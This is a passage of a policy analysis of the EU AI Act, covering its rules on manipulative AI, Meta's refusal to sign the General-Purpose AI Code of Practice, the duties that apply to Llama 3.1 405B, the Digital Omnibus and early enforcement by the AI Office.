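The new wording partly addresses Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objection that few vendors would admit to an intent to manipulate. It is also close to what BEUC and the Future of Life Institute wanted. Google and the EESC also asked for a clearer ban, so the recital on advertising cannot be credited to Facebook alone.

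The Act still does not define "subliminal", but the February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do. Freshfields summarises their definition as influence when the person remains unaware of it, how it works or what it does. Read literally, that is much closer to the broad reading that Bermúdez and colleagues preferred than to the psychologists' narrow one. For example, someone who sees a make-up advertisement matched to their personality knows that it is an advertisement, but probably not why it appeals to them.

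The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also state that using AI to personalise advertisements according to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative, as long as it does not use the prohibited techniques or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways. This makes the guidelines less alarming for Meta. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* adds that EU media law already bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications, so part of the rule was not new to advertisers.

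The make-up advertisement is therefore almost certainly legal, because buying make-up is not a significant harm. A harder case is a system that learns to show people gambling advertisements when they are least able to resist. The software could learn this from clicks alone, without anyone at the company planning it. Under the 2021 draft, the lack of intent and the purely financial loss would both have been strong defences. Under the final Act, neither is enough by itself, and the recital protects only advertising that is already legitimate.

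## Why did Meta reject the Code of Practice, and what does it want now?

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Code does go beyond the Act's wording in places. But two months earlier, Meta had told German officials that better drafting would not solve the problem, because it objected to the Act's rules on AI models, which the Code helps companies follow. Meta has since asked the EU to remove those rules, but they remain in force as of December 2026, and the Commission has begun to enforce them.

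### Which duties apply to Llama 3.1 405B

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

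Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for download in July 2024, is above both thresholds. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This matches a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

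An open-source model below the threshold is exempt from two of the four basic duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Llama 3.1 405B must meet all four.

| Duty | Open-source model below 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
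| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks | Does not apply | Applies |
| Reporting serious incidents | Does not apply | Applies |
| Securing the model against theft and attack | Does not apply | Applies |

Jackson (2025), in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, lists Llama among the models with systemic risk, but this is only true of the largest versions. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is under the threshold. It still may not qualify for the exemption, which requires a free and open-source licence. Llama 3.1's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and under the Commission's guidelines, a licence with that kind of limit is not free and open-source.

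Meta could contest the presumption that its 405B model poses systemic risk. The Act lets a provider argue that its model is an exception despite its training compute, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

Providers also have a grace period for older models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Llama 3.1 405B is one of these models, so if the start-up in Lyon builds its recruitment tool on it, the start-up cannot yet demand the information that Meta will have to provide.

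Newer models get no such delay, and Meta may not publish their weights (parameters). When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, Meta declined to say whether it would open the model's weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A model above the threshold would not get the exemption even with open weights.

### What the Code contains and what signing brings

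The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks later than planned. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, and it has three chapters:

- Transparency, which includes a standard form for documenting a model;
- Copyright, which sets out practical steps for complying with EU copyright law;
- Safety and Security, which is meant for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

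The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with mandatory duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that do not sign must show compliance "through other means" (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

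Suppose two companies release equally capable models and test them equally well, but only one has signed the Code. The signatory can show that it followed the Code's measures, while the other company has to persuade the regulator that its own methods meet the Act's more general wording, which probably means more questions and more legal work.

### Meta's objections to the draft

Meta attacked the Code before it was finished. In May 2025 it sent Germany's digital ministry and members of the Bundestag a two-page paper called *Why Europe needs to "Stop the Clock" and rethink the AI Act*, which is in the lobbying register published by the Deutscher Bundestag (2026). The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released in March and still the latest draft at the time, had two commitments for all providers and another 16 for providers of models with systemic risk.

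Meta's paper cited Siemens's complaint that the draft went beyond the Act. It also pointed out that the Code was late, which left companies little time before the August deadline. This criticism was fair, since companies received the final text only about three weeks before their duties began.

But most of the paper was about the Act itself. Meta argued that the EU had abandoned the risk-based approach by regulating models as well as their uses, without scientific evidence of new risks. It wrote that fixing the draft Code would not be enough to resolve these problems, and asked the Commission to pause the whole Act for at least two years. The final safety chapter had ten commitments instead of 16, but no version of the Code could have met Meta's objection to the Act.

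The paper also said that the systemic risks lawmakers feared had not materialised. That was easier to argue in 2025 than it is now. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, describes several high-profile hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign the Code of Practice. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

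The claim about scope is easier to check. Article 55 of the Act sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk but gives little detail on how to carry them out. The Code provides that detail, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises some of the Code's measures in a comparison of company safety policies. Two of these measures cover steps that Article 55 doesn't mention. Under Measure 4.2, signatories base "go/no-go decisions for model development, release, and use" on whether the systemic risks are acceptable, and under Measure 8.1, they assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation.

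Measure 4.2 is easy to defend as a reading of the Act, because a duty to reduce risks would mean little if a company could release a model regardless of its test results. Measure 8.1 is harder to defend this way, because it concerns how a company organises itself rather than how safe its model is.

The rules on outside testing better support Kaplan's claim. The Act's recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", which leaves providers a choice. The Code calls for independent external evaluators in addition to the company's own tests, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The Code's copyright chapter also goes further than the policy the Act requires, by including a contact point for complaints and safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright.

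The Code contains measures that the Act does not spell out, but "far beyond" seems too strong, because nearly all of them are ways of carrying out a duty that the Act already imposes. The idea of refusing to release a dangerous model was also not new to Meta. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, which it updated four days before Kaplan's statement, says that it will not release a model if it cannot reduce certain catastrophic risks enough. But Meta can rewrite that framework whenever it likes, whereas a signatory to the Code has to answer to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

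A company can also decline the extra measures by not signing, as Meta did. But not signing avoids those measures only if the AI Office judges non-signatories by the Act and not by the Code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Code is less voluntary than it looks, and Kaplan's complaint has more force. But Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers, and this is his reading of the office's requests. The Commission's own wording refers to compliance with the Act.

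### Does the Code create legal uncertainty?

Kaplan's other claim is weaker. Neither Bloomberg Law nor Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes an example of the uncertainties he had in mind. Meta gave many examples three months later, in a submission to the Commission on 14 October 2025, but most of them concern the Act rather than the Code. Meta complained that the Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without defining it, and up-to-date documentation without specifying which changes matter. It also said that providers had to use standardised testing methods that did not exist yet.

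The Code helps to fill these gaps. A company that wants to know what "adequate" security means can learn more from the Code's security measures than from that one word. If it refuses to sign, it is still subject to the same vague law but has less guidance.

The Code still leaves important judgements open, such as when a risk is acceptable. Meta treats this vagueness as a burden on companies, while Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, thinks it gives them too much freedom. She argues that companies still partly define compliance and safety by their own criteria, and that the AI Office cannot easily see or compare the choices they make. Both views can be right, since a company may benefit from setting its own standard and still not know whether the regulator will accept it.

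Meta's complaint about uncertainty is most convincing on copyright. Under Recital 106, a provider's copyright policy should meet EU standards no matter where the provider trained the model. Meta replied that copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where training happens should apply, and that a recital should not override this principle. The recital is meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage in the EU by training under looser rules elsewhere. That aim is reasonable, but recitals create no duties of their own, and the article on copyright policies does not settle whether EU standards apply to training outside the EU.

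### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Among them were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported the day before, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

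Meta could have done the same if it had objected only to the copyright chapter. It was still not on the Commission's list in September 2026, and there has been no sign since that it has joined.

The Commission responded to Kaplan's claims only in general terms. It said that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had found the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance, and that companies could still use another method. This addresses his claim of legal uncertainty better than his claim of overreach.

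### What Meta asked for next

In October 2025, the Commission was preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. Meta's submission that month asked the Commission to delete Chapter V, the part of the Act on general-purpose models. Meta also wanted implementation and enforcement of the whole Act paused while lawmakers rewrote it.

Its most detailed argument was about the 10²⁵ threshold. It said compute is a poor measure of danger, because a huge translation model may be harmless while a small model trained for influence operations may be dangerous. Efficient models such as China's DeepSeek R1 had also come close to the best American ones with much less compute. Meta added that companies could not measure compute precisely, noting that even the AI Office's guidelines allow a 30 per cent margin.

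The first two points are good, but the Act partly allows for them. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model has none. The measurement problem matters only for models near the threshold. If the true figure for Llama 3.1 405B were 30 per cent lower than Meta's, it would still be about 2.7 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

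On 11 March 2026 Meta repeated much of this in its response to the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's review of how the EU's digital laws work together. It described the rules on models as a late departure from the risk-based approach. It asked the EU to reconsider the chapter containing them, so that the Act would regulate high-risk applications and leave the underlying technology to existing law. It also said that the Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, did too little.

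Meta argued in its response that the Act's evidence was out of date, because the Commission had finished its impact assessment about eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared. That is true, and the assessment did not examine the cost of the later rules on models. Meta was less careful with the old cost figures. It cited up to €330,000 per high-risk product for setting up a quality management system, but that estimate is for a company without one, and Commission staff believed that few AI companies were in that position.

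Meta called the high-risk categories too broad, as Facebook had in 2021, but this time it named biometrics and employment. It wanted the high-risk label to apply only to systems that pose material, demonstrable risks, and it wanted a proportionality test for every duty that comes with the label. It said the rules might mistakenly cover tools such as translation, scheduling and administrative assistants.

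These examples don't help its case much, because the exceptions in Article 6(3) probably cover most such tools already, unless they profile people. The October submission contains examples closer to Meta's own business. They include software that identifies public figures in photographs, and "matching solutions" in employment, the latter of which Meta wanted the law to exclude explicitly. Meta did not mention job advertisements, but depending on the wording, the exclusion could have covered software that decides who sees the haulage firm's vacancy in Rotterdam, since it matches people with jobs.

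The March response also criticised how the EU enforces the Act. Meta said that the AI Office, the AI Board, a scientific panel and an advisory forum have overlapping roles. By early 2026, 19 of the 27 member states had missed the deadline for naming their national authorities. Meta wanted clearer roles and more central coordination by the Commission, to avoid the inconsistent enforcement it says it has faced under the GDPR.

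The missed deadlines are good evidence that national enforcement was not ready, but they don't count against Chapter V, because the AI Office supervises the models directly under that chapter. Meta most wants to remove Chapter V, even though that chapter already has the single central regulator Meta wants for the rest of the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Meta got part of what it wanted from the Omnibus. The final package postponed the rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, as Help Net Security's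 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

Chapter V stayed in the Act. During the negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that delaying the high-risk rules would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over models.

It is hard to say how much Meta's lobbying contributed to the delay. In September 2025 Meta sent the German digital ministry a paper urging Germany to help shape the Omnibus and hold structured talks with industry. In it, Meta named the AI Act among the laws that most needed changing. But it also pointed out that more than 46 industry leaders had called for a grace period, and the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late. The Commission therefore had reasons to postpone those rules apart from Meta's lobbying.

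### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require a company to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, its maximum fine would be close to $5 billion.

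The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. The requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models were also asked about safety, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model and how much access they give outside evaluators.

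Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. She said the office had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. It is therefore unclear whether refusing to sign the Code has brought Meta the extra scrutiny Kroet described.

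Companies that signed the Code have still faced questions from the Commission. In November it asked two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more details about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

The office can now go further. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that sets out how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission conducts cases that may end in a fine. There have been no reports of such access or cases so far. Staffing may be one constraint. Lawfare cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for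 supervising models by 2030.

Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have since urged EU leaders to enforce the rules in full, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also ask the EU to check for itself what companies report about their models, including how much compute they used. Meta had cited the difficulty of measuring compute as a reason to drop the threshold, but the signatories want regulators to learn to verify it.
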